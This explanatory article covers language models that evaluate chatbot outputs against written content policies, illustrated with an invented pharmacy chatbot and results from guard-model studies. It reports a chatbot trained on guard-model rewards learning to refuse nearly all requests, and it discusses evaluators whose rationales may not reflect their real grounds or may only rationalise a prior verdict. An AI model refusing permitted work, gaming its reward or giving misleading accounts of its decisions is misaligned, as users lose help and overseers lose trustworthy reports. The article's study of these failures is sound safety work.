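# Language models as evaluators of generated content against written policies

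## What an automated policy evaluator is and where it is used

An automated policy evaluator is a language model that receives a written set of rules and a piece of content, and reports whether the content breaks the rules. A language model is a program that has learned to read and write prose from large amounts of text. Companies that run chatbots use evaluators to check what their chatbots write, and online platforms use them to check what their members post.

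Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, a study from Google, define a policy as any set of natural-language rules that a platform uses to decide whether to prohibit content on safety grounds. A list of forbidden topics captures rather little of what a real policy requires. Policies also define terms, give reasons and set out exceptions, so they are long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. Of Meta's total, 21,288 words are details of enforcement and only 1,854 describe the forbidden categories.

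The output is the generated content under evaluation. The user prompt is the request the output responds to, along with any earlier turns of the conversation. The verdict is the evaluator's decision, which may be a choice between violation and no violation or a list of the rules the output breaks. Many evaluators also write a rationale, which explains the verdict and can be compared with the policy by a person. A guard model is an evaluator trained specifically for safety checks, and it is usually smaller than a general-purpose model.

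### The pharmacy chatbot

A small invented case makes these terms concrete. A pharmacy runs a chatbot for its customers under a policy of four rules:

1. Give no personal dose for a prescription medicine.
2. As an exception to rule 1, the chatbot may quote the printed label.
3. Reveal no customer data.
4. If the user describes an overdose, direct the user to emergency help.

The chatbot's output is "Yes, you can take two of those every four hours." An evaluator might return the verdict "violation, rule 1" with the rationale that the output gives the user a specific dose. Whether that verdict is right depends on what "those" are, which the output alone doesn't show.

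The policy is short but contains three kinds of rules. Rules 1 and 3 forbid something. Rule 2 narrows rule 1, so an evaluator that overlooks it will flag harmless answers. Rule 4 requires an action, so the chatbot can break it with a polite reply that leaves out the emergency number.

### Trained classifiers and evaluators that read the policy

The older way to automate such checks is to train a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe according to the policy, and training adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the policy. It has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

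A newer evaluator reads the policy each time it judges an output, so its owner can change its verdicts by editing the policy. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer, "The label on your box reads: one tablet twice a day." Rule 2 permits this. If the pharmacy deletes rule 2, the same answer violates rule 1, and an evaluator that follows the policy will start flagging it. A trained classifier would keep passing such answers until someone relabelled the examples and retrained it.

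*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on checking images, treats acceptability as dependent on both the image and the policy in force. Its benchmark combines seven risk categories with five moderation scenarios to produce 28 policy variants, and it measures whether a model's verdict on the same image changes when the policy does. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for text conversations, goes further by requiring a model to name every rule that a conversation violates, including rules from unfamiliar policies that appear only in the model's instructions.

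Tests of this kind are necessary because an evaluator given a policy may still judge by habits from its training. For example, a rude reply from the pharmacy's chatbot breaks none of the four rules, but an evaluator that has learned to treat insults as unsafe may flag it anyway. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for text and images, concludes that such a model must learn to recognise when a risk falls outside the active policy. Majumdar and colleagues found that a Llama Guard model (from Meta's family of guard models) reached an F1 of only 0.14 on random Bluesky posts, where 1 is perfect, while the general model from which Meta had derived it reached 0.44. Giving the Llama Guard model Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

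Trained classifiers are still useful because they are fast and cheap to run. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy text. Being able to revise the policy easily matters little for a harm whose definition hardly changes. OpenAI released a new detection tool for one such harm in November 2026, announcing it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

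### From human moderators to policy-reading models

Written content policies are much older than language models. Human moderators first applied them, with some help from crude software that searched for forbidden words or compared files with a list of known files. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, recall that in 1996 residents of the English town of Scunthorpe could not register with the internet provider AOL because a profanity filter had found a four-letter profanity in the town's name.

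Trained classifiers were the next step. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, describes the pipeline that became standard: experts write guidelines, annotators use them to label content, and engineers train a model on the labels. A typical product is OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, introduced in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022), which has fixed categories such as sexual, hateful and violent content. The pipeline's weak point is that guidelines change and, as Palla and colleagues note, relabeling the old data is often impractical.

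OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023) proposes skipping most of that pipeline. Policy experts write a policy and use it to label a small set of examples. GPT-4, then the company's leading model, reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. The experts study the disagreements, ask the model for its reasons, and rewrite ambiguous passages, repeating the process until they are satisfied. Because a disagreement may expose a badly written rule, the procedure tests the policy as much as the model. OpenAI said it reduces months of work to hours.

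Four months later Meta released the first Llama Guard, a fairly small model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023, *Llama Guard*) labelled about 14,000 prompts and responses using six categories of harm, then trained the model on three quarters of them and kept the rest for evaluation. They put the category descriptions in the model's instructions and gave it separate tasks for judging the user's message and the chatbot's reply. To make the model rely on the descriptions, they sometimes removed the category an example violated from the instructions and relabelled the example "safe".

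This may not have made Llama Guard a real policy reader. Inan and colleagues present it as adaptable, but on a test set built around OpenAI's categories, its score rose only from 0.837 to 0.847, where 1 is perfect, when they gave it those categories. Adding a few examples to the instructions raised the score to 0.872. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) class Llama Guard with the tools whose categories are fixed in the model's weights. It is perhaps best seen as a transitional form between those tools and real policy readers.

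The simplest way to use early general-purpose models as evaluators was to give them the policy document along with the text to classify. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024), Willner and Chakrabarti, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Meta, judged this method too slow and too expensive for live moderation and hoped for faster, cheaper specialised models. Such models began to appear in 2025. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced a small guard model for policies that users write, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard followed in October. AdaGuard, from the bank Capital One, takes a list of policies and returns a verdict on each, writing out its reasoning only when it predicts that the case is hard.

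The newest group, "decision models", returns scores for a set of predefined answers instead of writing prose. PolicyLM, which Ponak and colleagues announced in October 2026, reads a policy and scores several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat. OpenAI made a similar service generally available the same month. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as up to ten times faster than the underlying model in ordinary use. The objection that language models are too slow to use as evaluators is now much weaker.

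### Counting errors

An evaluator can err by missing a violation or by flagging an output that complies with the policy. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of which break the policy, and the evaluator's verdicts are as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Complies | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

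The base rate is the share of all outputs that break the policy (here 200 of 10,000, or 2%). Recall is the share of violations that the evaluator flags (180 of 200, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of compliant outputs that it flags (490 of 9,800, or 5%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (180 of 670, or about 27%). F1, the score in the Llama Guard comparison on Bluesky, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Calculating any of these figures requires knowing the correct verdicts, which usually means that people have labelled the outputs.

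Most newcomers find the last of the four percentages surprising. The evaluator catches nine violations in ten and errs on only one compliant output in twenty, and still nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong. The reason is that compliant outputs outnumber violations 49 to 1, so that a small fraction of the former exceeds a large fraction of the latter. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

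precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

At a base rate of 50%, the same evaluator would have a precision of about 95%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is not a useful measure here because an evaluator that never flagged anything would score 98%, higher than the 94.9% in the table.

Real data show the same effect. Majumdar and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 1,000 random Bluesky posts, of which human annotators judged 2.7% to be violations, and on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, where the figure was 83.7%. Precision was 0.31 on the random posts and 0.87 on the moderated ones. Recall was also higher on the moderated posts, at 0.98 compared with 0.58, so the base rate doesn't explain the whole difference. Yet the published numbers imply that the model wrongly flagged roughly three quarters of the compliant moderated posts and under 4% of the compliant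 random ones, presumably because the compliant moderated posts were borderline cases. A buyer therefore needs the base rate to interpret a precision figure.

### Three uses and what an error costs in each

The most familiar use is in deployment, where the evaluator checks the chatbot's outputs before they reach the customer. OpenAI has an internal evaluator, Safety Reasoner, that checks the outputs of its image generator and its video model Sora 2 step by step and blocks unsafe ones during generation. In areas such as biology and self-harm, a small classifier with high recall first picks out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. Errors in deployment can affect individual customers directly. A customer may swallow the wrong dose if the pharmacy's evaluator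 misses a violation, or get no answer to a question about what the label says if it flags a compliant output.

An operator can also use the evaluator to screen content before human review instead of letting it block anything. A false alarm then wastes a reviewer's time, and a miss matters more if the evaluator decides which items reviewers never see. Thomas and colleagues tried this on a live review queue at Google that covered more than 20 policies. The evaluator achieved a recall of 95.1% and could settle 41.5% of the queue automatically, which implies that about one violation in twenty would have left the queue without human review. They prioritize high precision when the evaluator instead sends urgent cases straight to enforcement.

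Developers also use evaluators to score a model in safety tests. They send the model a fixed set of prompts, often hostile ones, and the evaluator counts the violations among the replies. Wrong verdicts here don't harm customers, but they make the count misleading, and someone may use it to decide whether to release the model. The measured violation rate is *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*), true catches plus false alarms. For the evaluator in the table, this is 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. If the pharmacy's engineers then halved the true rate to 1%, the measured rate would fall only to about 5.9%, and they might conclude that their work had achieved little.

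Two evaluators can also disagree widely about the same model. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) used two evaluators to assess responses from Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot model from Alibaba, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. A large general-purpose model rated 47.5% of the responses safe, while WildGuard, a guard model, rated 64.7% safe. This gap does not necessarily mean that either evaluator made a mistake, since each applies its own standard of safety. But a safety score means little unless the reader knows which evaluator and policy produced it.

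The third use is in training, where an evaluator can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The evaluator's errors are more dangerous here than in other uses, because training also reinforces answers that scored well by mistake. If the pharmacy's evaluator regularly overlooked doses in sentences that begin with "Yes, you can", training could teach the chatbot to give doses in that form.

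A model rewarded only for passing a policy evaluator can learn to refuse almost everything, even when the evaluator's verdicts are correct. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 when its guard model, Qwen3Guard, judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The share of responses that a general-purpose model judged safe rose to 99.7%, but the refusal rate also rose, from 12.9% to 96.6%, on a test set of 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. The model had learned to refuse because a refusal is nearly always safe. Similarly, a pharmacy chatbot that answered every question by declining to discuss medicines would break neither rule 1 nor rule 3, but it would be useless.

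To fix this, the team added a second model that scores helpfulness, with a heavy penalty for unsafe responses and a lighter one for refusals. Refusals fell to 5.3%. The team left Qwen3Guard out of the final safety measurement because the chatbot might have learned to satisfy that evaluator specifically, and used the other two again. The general-purpose model rated 86.5% of the new responses safe, and WildGuard rated 98.1% safe.

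## How an evaluator turns a written policy into a verdict

Checking an output against a policy takes six steps. Some evaluators write out the steps, and others return a verdict immediately. The steps therefore describe what a correct verdict requires, which may differ from what the model does internally.

### One evaluation, step by step

A customer tells the pharmacy's chatbot that a prescription painkiller isn't helping at the usual dose. The chatbot answers, "The label on your box reads: one tablet twice a day. Since that isn't helping, you can take two at a time." To check this answer, the pharmacy's software assembles a prompt from instructions, the policy and the content. In short form it might read:

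> Judge only the chatbot's answer, and only against the rules below.
>
> Policy: (1) Give no personal dose for a prescription medicine. (2) As an exception to rule 1, the chatbot may quote the printed label. (3) Reveal no customer data. (4) If the user describes an overdose, direct the user to emergency help.
>
> Content: A customer says that a prescription painkiller isn't helping at the usual dose. The chatbot answers, "The label on your box reads: one tablet twice a day. Since that isn't helping, you can take two at a time."
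>
> Return 1 for a violation or 0 for none, the numbers of the rules broken, and a one-sentence reason.

According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the open-source safety organisation ROOST, the operator puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the content in the user message. A sample prompt in NVIDIA's *Evaluation Methodology* opens by telling the evaluator to judge only the assistant's last response, and adds that the user may say anything. Without such a line, an evaluator might flag the pharmacy's chatbot for something the customer wrote.

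An operator who uses another company's general-purpose model may not control the whole prompt. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) points out that the policy is then one of several layers of instructions, and that the model is supposed to follow it only where it agrees with the layers above. An instruction that the operator didn't write can therefore override a policy rule that looks absolute.

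The evaluator next finds the rules that apply. Rules 1 and 2 apply because the answer mentions doses. Rule 3 doesn't apply because the answer contains no customer data, and rule 4 doesn't because the customer describes no overdose. In a long policy, many rules share a topic with the output without applying to it. In a sample trace from *SingGuard*, the evaluator examines a photograph of a rhinoceros near water. It notes that a rule about wildlife near water is relevant to the scene, and correctly concludes that the picture doesn't break it.

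The evaluator then looks for evidence that each condition is met. Rule 1 has three conditions: the answer must give a dose, the dose must be personal, and the medicine must need a prescription. "You can take two at a time" meets the first two, and the customer's message shows whether the medicine needs a prescription. Models often fail at this step by matching words. In *SafePyramid*, GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook statements that the chatbot had only reported or denied for the chatbot's own views. An evaluator that makes this mistake would flag "I can't tell you to take two tablets", which mentions a dose but doesn't give one.

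The evaluator then checks for exceptions. Rule 2 permits the chatbot's first sentence, which quotes the label, but not its second. A common error in *SafePyramid* was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, while missing context that showed the exception didn't hold. In this case, the word "label" could lead an evaluator to excuse the whole answer. Rules can also interact in other ways. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images with text, distinguishes rules that override another rule, rules that shift another's boundary, and rules that must be satisfied before another applies.

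The verdict is "violation" if any rule is still broken after the exceptions are applied. Here, only rule 1 is still broken, so the verdict is "violation". When an output breaks several rules that carry different consequences, the policy should state which consequence takes precedence.

Finally, the evaluator returns its answer in a fixed format, because another program usually has to read it:

```
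{"violation": 1, "rule_ids": [1],
 "rationale": "The second sentence recommends two tablets, which goes beyond the label."}
```

The simplest verdict format is a single character, 0 or 1. OpenAI advises operators to state the format near the top of the policy and repeat it just before the examples.

### The whole policy at once, or one rule at a time

The pharmacy's prompt contains the whole policy, so one call to the model checks the content against all four rules. The pharmacy could instead make four calls, each with the same content and a single rule. Many guard models can only answer yes or no, so separate calls are the only way to learn from them which rules an output breaks. *SingGuard* also reports that separate checks are more reliable than a joint prompt, where unrelated rules interfere with one another, but it gives no accuracy figures for the comparison.

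Separate calls take more computation because the model has to process the content again for each rule. Suppose a policy has *K* rules of *r* tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) and the content has *c* tokens. One joint call processes *c* + *Kr* tokens, while separate calls process *K*(*c* + *r*). For a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 30 rules of 50 tokens, that means 2,500 tokens for the joint call and 31,500 for the separate calls. SingGuard avoids much of this extra computation by processing the content once and checking all the rules in parallel, with a mask that prevents the model from using one rule's text while it judges another. With 30 rules, this made the smallest SingGuard model more than five times as fast.

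Exceptions are the rules most likely to be misapplied when an operator puts each rule in a separate call. If the chatbot only quotes the label, an evaluator given only rule 1 may well report a violation, because the permission to quote is in rule 2. A separate call for rule 2 doesn't correct this, since no output can violate a permission.

The pharmacy can solve this by writing the exception into the rule: "Give no personal dose for a prescription medicine, except by quoting the printed label." NVIDIA does this in its sample policies. One forbids a company chatbot to engage with toxic content but, in the same text, makes an exception for questions about workplace harassment. Alternatively, the software can attach exceptions to the rules they refer to.

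The rule-by-rule test in *SafePyramid* organises the relevant context for the model in a similar way. It raised the average score of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model from 23.6% to 52.4%, but raised GPT-5.5's only from 54.2% to 55.5%. Within that average, GPT-5.5 gained 13 points on policies with exceptions and conditions written in ordinary terms, and lost 6 points on policies whose rules were independent. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from working out in advance which rules belong together. A strong model with a short policy gains little from separate calls.

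*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) proposes a compromise that needs only one call. The evaluator first identifies what the user actually wants, since a harmful request may be disguised as role-play. It then selects the few rules that might apply and assesses each one. Its verdict must name the rules broken.

### Training an evaluator to follow the text

To measure how far evaluators rely on habits from training, Li and colleagues took content that violated a rule in a supplied list and deleted only that rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, gave that verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step. DynaGuard-8B, although built for user-written policies, gave it in only 36%. Changing the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy, from 81.7% to 74.2%. The three models tested did use the policy, since their accuracy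 fell by 12 to 20 points when it was removed entirely, but their verdicts often didn't depend on the particular rule that the content broke.

OpenAI's remedy was to train its internal evaluator, Safety Reasoner, by giving a model policies and content to label and rewarding it when its labels matched human experts' judgments. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are an open version of the same approach, built from OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model labelled content correctly under several policies at once in 46.3% of cases, compared with 32.5% for the gpt-oss model it was built from.

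A gpt-oss-safeguard model writes its reasoning in one channel and its final answer in another. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and higher effort lets the model work through more sections of the policy before it answers. OpenAI advises against running the model on all content and suggests pairing it with Osprey, ROOST's open-source rules engine. In that setup, fixed rules handle clear cases such as keyword matches, and Osprey calls the model only for ambiguous ones such as satire or coded language.

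#### CoPE

Willner and Chakrabarti hoped for small specialised evaluators in 2024 and later built one. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 that reads a policy and a text and returns a 0 or 1 in under a fifth of a second.

Contradictory Example Training shows a model the same text under policies that require opposite labels. For example, a slighting remark about a minority may violate a broad hate-speech policy but not a narrow one that forbids only violent threats against a few listed groups. A model that has only learned what hate speech usually looks like will get one of the two labels wrong, so getting both right requires reading the policy.

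For each of seven subjects, the team wrote a moderate policy and four variants, which ranged from very permissive to very strict and used different wording. For some subjects, they then made three to five further versions of each policy by removing a definition or a subcategory, such as one protected group, and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. One subject could therefore have 15 to 25 policies, each with its own labels for the same texts.

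This only works if the policies are clear. If a policy is vague, the model can do well by guessing what most people would find offensive. The team therefore tested each draft with a procedure called Binocular Labeling. They asked Claude 3 Opus to reword the policy without changing its meaning, then had SafetyKit, a moderation tool powered by GPT-4, label the same texts under both wordings. People reviewed only the texts whose labels differed, corrected the labels and rewrote the policy where it was ambiguous. The team repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. They also excluded criteria that depend on information outside the text, such as whether a claim is true or what its author intended, so CoPE's results are little evidence of how well it applies rules that need such context.

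The table gives precision, recall and F1 for CoPE and GPT-4o. It gives only F1 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model, and for two guard models with fixed categories, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (internal) | 89 / 93 / 91 | 97 / 78 / 87 | 73 | 74 | 80 |
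| Hate speech (Ethos) | 80 / 88 / 84 | 91 / 78 / 84 | 74 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxic speech | 93 / 87 / 90 | 64 / 89 / 75 | 49 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 96 / 83 / 89 | 95 / 72 / 82 | 64 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 83 / 93 / 88 | 84 / 93 / 88 | 70 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 69 / 78 / 73 | 100 / 17 / 30 | 50 | – | 52 |

CoPE matches or beats GPT-4o on every row, which is impressive for a model that Chakrabarti and colleagues put at about 1% of GPT-4o's size. However, five of the six test sets are the team's own. They withheld the test texts and some policy variants from training, but they labeled the test and training data by the same procedure, which gives CoPE an advantage. On Ethos, the one outside benchmark, CoPE only ties with GPT-4o, and the two fixed-category guard models come within two points. The team also tested violent threats and drug sales but published no separate figures for them.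 All the tests were in English, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The team does not report how often CoPE changes its verdict on a text when the policy changes, which would be the most direct test of their method.

#### SingGuard

*SingGuard*, from the Chinese company Ant Group, applies a similar idea to images as well as text, and does report results for changed policies. To make training examples, the researchers took a labelled item, edited the rule it fell under, and worked out the label again under the edited rule. The edits might, for instance, widen the rule's scope, add an exemption or require different evidence. The researchers also varied whether the model saw the full policy, part of it, a single rule or a list of titles. In the examples with written reasoning, the model learned to mark each rule as hit, not hit or not applicable, and to conclude "safe" only after going through the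 whole policy.

The test compares the label an item would have under SingGuard's default rules with the correct label under the rules supplied. The baseline is Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. The figures show accuracy when SingGuard reasons in full.

| Default label → correct label | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe → safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
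| Safe → unsafe (a new rule forbids it) | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Unsafe → safe (no active rule forbids it) | 73.8% | 72.2% |

SingGuard is much better than the general-purpose model at enforcing new rules, but no better at allowing content the policy no longer forbids. It still flagged about 28% of the items in the last row. If the pharmacy dropped a rule against a familiar kind of harm, it could not count on such an evaluator to stop enforcing that rule.

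### Writing a policy that a model can apply

Since training only partly solves the problem, operators also need to write policies that leave the model little room for interpretation. OpenAI recommends four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six short examples close to the line, on both sides of it. The spam policy in OpenAI's guide, for instance, allows the vague boast "This tool changes lives" but forbids a guarantee of 10,000 new followers overnight. OpenAI also warns against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending unclear cases to a person.

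This advice would change a vague version of the pharmacy's first rule as follows.

| Vague rule | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|
| The chatbot should generally avoid giving advice about doses. | The chatbot must not tell a user how much of a prescription medicine to take, or how often. Agreeing to an amount the user proposes counts as telling. Exception: the chatbot may quote the printed label word for word. Violation: "You can take two at a time." No violation: "The label reads: one tablet twice a day." If it is unclear whether the medicine needs a prescription, send the case to a pharmacist. |

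The rewritten rule also covers "Yes, you can take two of those every four hours". The "yes" no longer matters, and if nobody can tell what "those" are, a pharmacist decides.

Making a rule more precise can change what it forbids, so the more precise rule is not always better. Chakrabarti and colleagues contrast "prohibit offensive content about protected groups" with a rule that prohibits calls for violence, defines violence, and lists the protected groups. The second rule is easier to apply, but it permits many insults that the first would forbid. Whoever rewrites the rule has to decide whether the operator wants to permit those insults.

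Length is harder to get right. In OpenAI's early tests, gpt-oss-safeguard worked best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although it could give reasonable answers with about 10,000. By the usual estimate of three words to four tokens, 600 tokens is about 450 words, roughly a seventh of the length of Bluesky's policy. OpenAI suggests compressing each category of a long policy to between 300 and 600 tokens. Exceptions are easy to cut in the process. OpenAI also reports that putting several policies in one prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount, so an operator with many categories may need a separate call for each.

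A policy that looks clear to its author can still produce inconsistent verdicts from a model. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions on the same content. Binocular Labeling uses this weakness, and an operator can do the same on a small scale by rewording a draft policy, running both versions on a few hundred outputs and reading the cases where the verdicts differ.

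### Whether the rationale gives the real grounds

An evaluator's rationale can mislead an operator who is trying to find out why a verdict went wrong. It may misstate the policy or the output, which the operator can catch by checking it against both. It may also be accurate and persuasive but have played no part in producing the verdict, and the operator can't detect that by reading it more carefully.

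OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was asked to interpret. OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning text directly because it was concerned that doing so could make the text less useful for monitoring the model. But rewarding the correct label does not discourage the model from misquoting a rule while reaching that label. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, found that similar errors were widespread in guard models for images. Some rationales described things that were not in the picture, and others described the picture correctly but misjudged what it meant for safety. More accurate or larger models did not consistently make fewer of these errors, so an evaluator's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its explanations.

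A rationale can influence a verdict only if the model writes the rationale first, because a language model generates text from left to right. NVIDIA asks for the reason first. OpenAI recommends a decision followed by a short justification, but gpt-oss-safeguard reasons in a separate channel before it writes either. SingGuard writes "safe" or "unsafe" before it reasons. Its developers recognised that the reasoning might simply rationalise that first word, so in the later stage of training they rewarded the model for its final answer and left the first word out of the update, to make it easier for the reasoning to overturn the initial verdict.

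Reasoning written before a verdict may still have little influence on it. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) had guard models generate their reasoning several times for the same input, and the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. The paper concludes that the verdict is fixed before the reasoning begins, but that doesn't quite follow, since sound reasoning would also reach the same verdict each time. The paper's stronger evidence is that a model trained to give the verdict directly did as well as one trained to reason first.

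Reasoning seems to help more when the policy is unfamiliar or its rules interact. In *SafePyramid*, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort hardly changed its score on independent rules but added 5.5 points when there were exceptions and conditions, and 14.5 when the policy also used invented concepts. Full reasoning helped *SingGuard* less, raising its accuracy on changed policies from 72.0% to 74.2% while increasing the time per item from 0.43 to 7.28 seconds. A hybrid mode, which reasons only when the model is unsure of its first answer, reached 73.8% in 0.67 seconds.

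*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) observes that few developers have checked whether their evaluators' explanations are faithful. *ConsisGuard* (2026) sensibly proposes that the rationale should apply the supplied policy correctly and that the verdict should follow from the rationale. CoPE gives no rationale for a reviewer to check.

The pharmacy's software can test part of this standard automatically. It can confirm that the cited rule exists and that any words quoted from the output appear there, although such quotations may also copy a customer's details into the pharmacy's records. It can then run the evaluation again without the cited rule, as Li and colleagues did. If the evaluator still reports a violation without rule 1, and the output breaks no other rule, then the verdict was not really based on rule 1, however convincing the rationale. If the verdict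 changes, rule 1 did matter, but the explanation of how it applied could still be wrong.

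## How accurately evaluators apply written policies

*SafePyramid*, released in June 2026 by researchers from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, is probably the most thorough public test of how accurately language models apply written policies. It contains 1,000 invented conversations between a user and a chatbot on ten subjects, including fraud, privacy and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies and 61,699 distinct rules. The evaluator must name every rule the chatbot broke.

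### The SafePyramid results

The easiest policies average 16 separate rules, and the chatbot has broken five or six of them. About half of the 16 are distractors, which concern the topic of the conversation but forbid something the chatbot didn't do. The middle policies average 29 rules. They keep the rules from the easiest policies and add exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can make another rule stricter. The hardest policies average 33 rules and express similar requirements through an invented regulatory framework, whose terms are defined only in the policy. Knowledge of real privacy law, for example, is therefore little help to an evaluator.

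The strictest measure is exact match, the share of conversations for which the evaluator lists every rule the chatbot broke and no others. Each cell in the table gives two exact-match percentages, the first for when the evaluator reads the whole policy at once and the second for when it judges one rule at a time.

| Evaluator | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
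| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 / 47.8 | 35.3 / 51.5 | 12.9 / 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 / – | 30.4 / – | 13.7 / – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0 / – | 30.2 / – | 13.1 / – |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 / – | 19.3 / – | 3.5 / – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 / 46.5 | 2.0 / 42.3 | 0.2 / 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8 / 37.5 | 2.3 / 28.4 | 0.0 / 5.2 |
| DynaGuard-8B | – / 6.5 | – / 0.0 | – / 0.1 |

*SafePyramid* ranks GPT-5.5 first of ten general-purpose models by an average that is more lenient than exact matching, but Claude Opus 4.7 found the exact set more often at two of the three levels. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's score drops from 38.6% to 2.0% when the policy includes exceptions and conditions. The score rises to 42.3% when the model judges one rule at a time and is given the relevant exceptions and conditions with each rule.

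DynaGuard-8B scored close to zero even when given one rule at a time, yet it labels about 80% of conversations correctly on DynaBench, a test made by DynaGuard's developers. Many DynaBench rules are simple instructions such as "Never use emojis", so a high score on it is weak evidence that a model can apply safety rules accurately.

These scores exclude conversations that a model refused to judge. GPT-5.5 refused to judge 7.9% of all conversations, and counting those refusals as failures would lower its average exact match over the three levels from 34.9% to about 32%. An operator needs a fallback for such cases.

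### Why exact-match figures look low

An evaluator that judges nearly every rule correctly can still make at least one mistake on most lists of rules. If it judges each of *n* rules correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right with probability *p*ⁿ. If it gets a whole list of 16 rules right 54% of the time, *p* is the sixteenth root of 0.54, or about 0.96. With the same accuracy per rule, it would get all four of the pharmacy's rules right about 86% of the time.

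A second figure from *SafePyramid*, the rule disagreement rate, supports this estimate. It is the share of rules on the evaluator's list or the correct list that appear on only one of the two. The rate is 10.3% for GPT-5.5 on separate rules. With 5.5 broken rules per conversation, that is about 0.6 mistakes in 16 rules, or again about 96% accuracy.

The policy grew from 16 rules to 29, which could by itself explain the fall from 54.0% to 35.3%, since an evaluator that stayed at 96% accuracy per rule would drop to about 33%. *SafePyramid* instead takes the fall as evidence that exceptions and conditions are substantially harder than separate rules. The added rules may still be harder in some respects, because easy rules can mask hard ones in an average. Accuracy per rule does decline on invented frameworks. The disagreement rate there is 30.8%, which implies two to three mistakes per conversation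 and an accuracy per rule of 91% to 94%.

When an evaluator lists the broken rules incorrectly, the list is usually close to correct. One of *SafePyramid*'s lenient measures allows up to one missed rule and one wrongly added rule in a conversation with five to nine broken rules. By that measure, GPT-5.5 scores 84.8% on separate rules, 74.6% on rules with exceptions and conditions, and 44.5% on invented frameworks.

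An accuracy of 96% per rule is less impressive than it sounds, because the chatbot breaks only a minority of the rules. An evaluator that never reported a violation would be correct on 66% of the separate rules and 79% of the rules in invented frameworks. An exact-match score also cannot be converted into the accuracy of a yes-or-no verdict on whether the output breaks the policy. An evaluator that lists five of six broken rules fails on exact match, but its verdict that the output breaks the policy is correct.

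### What evaluators get wrong

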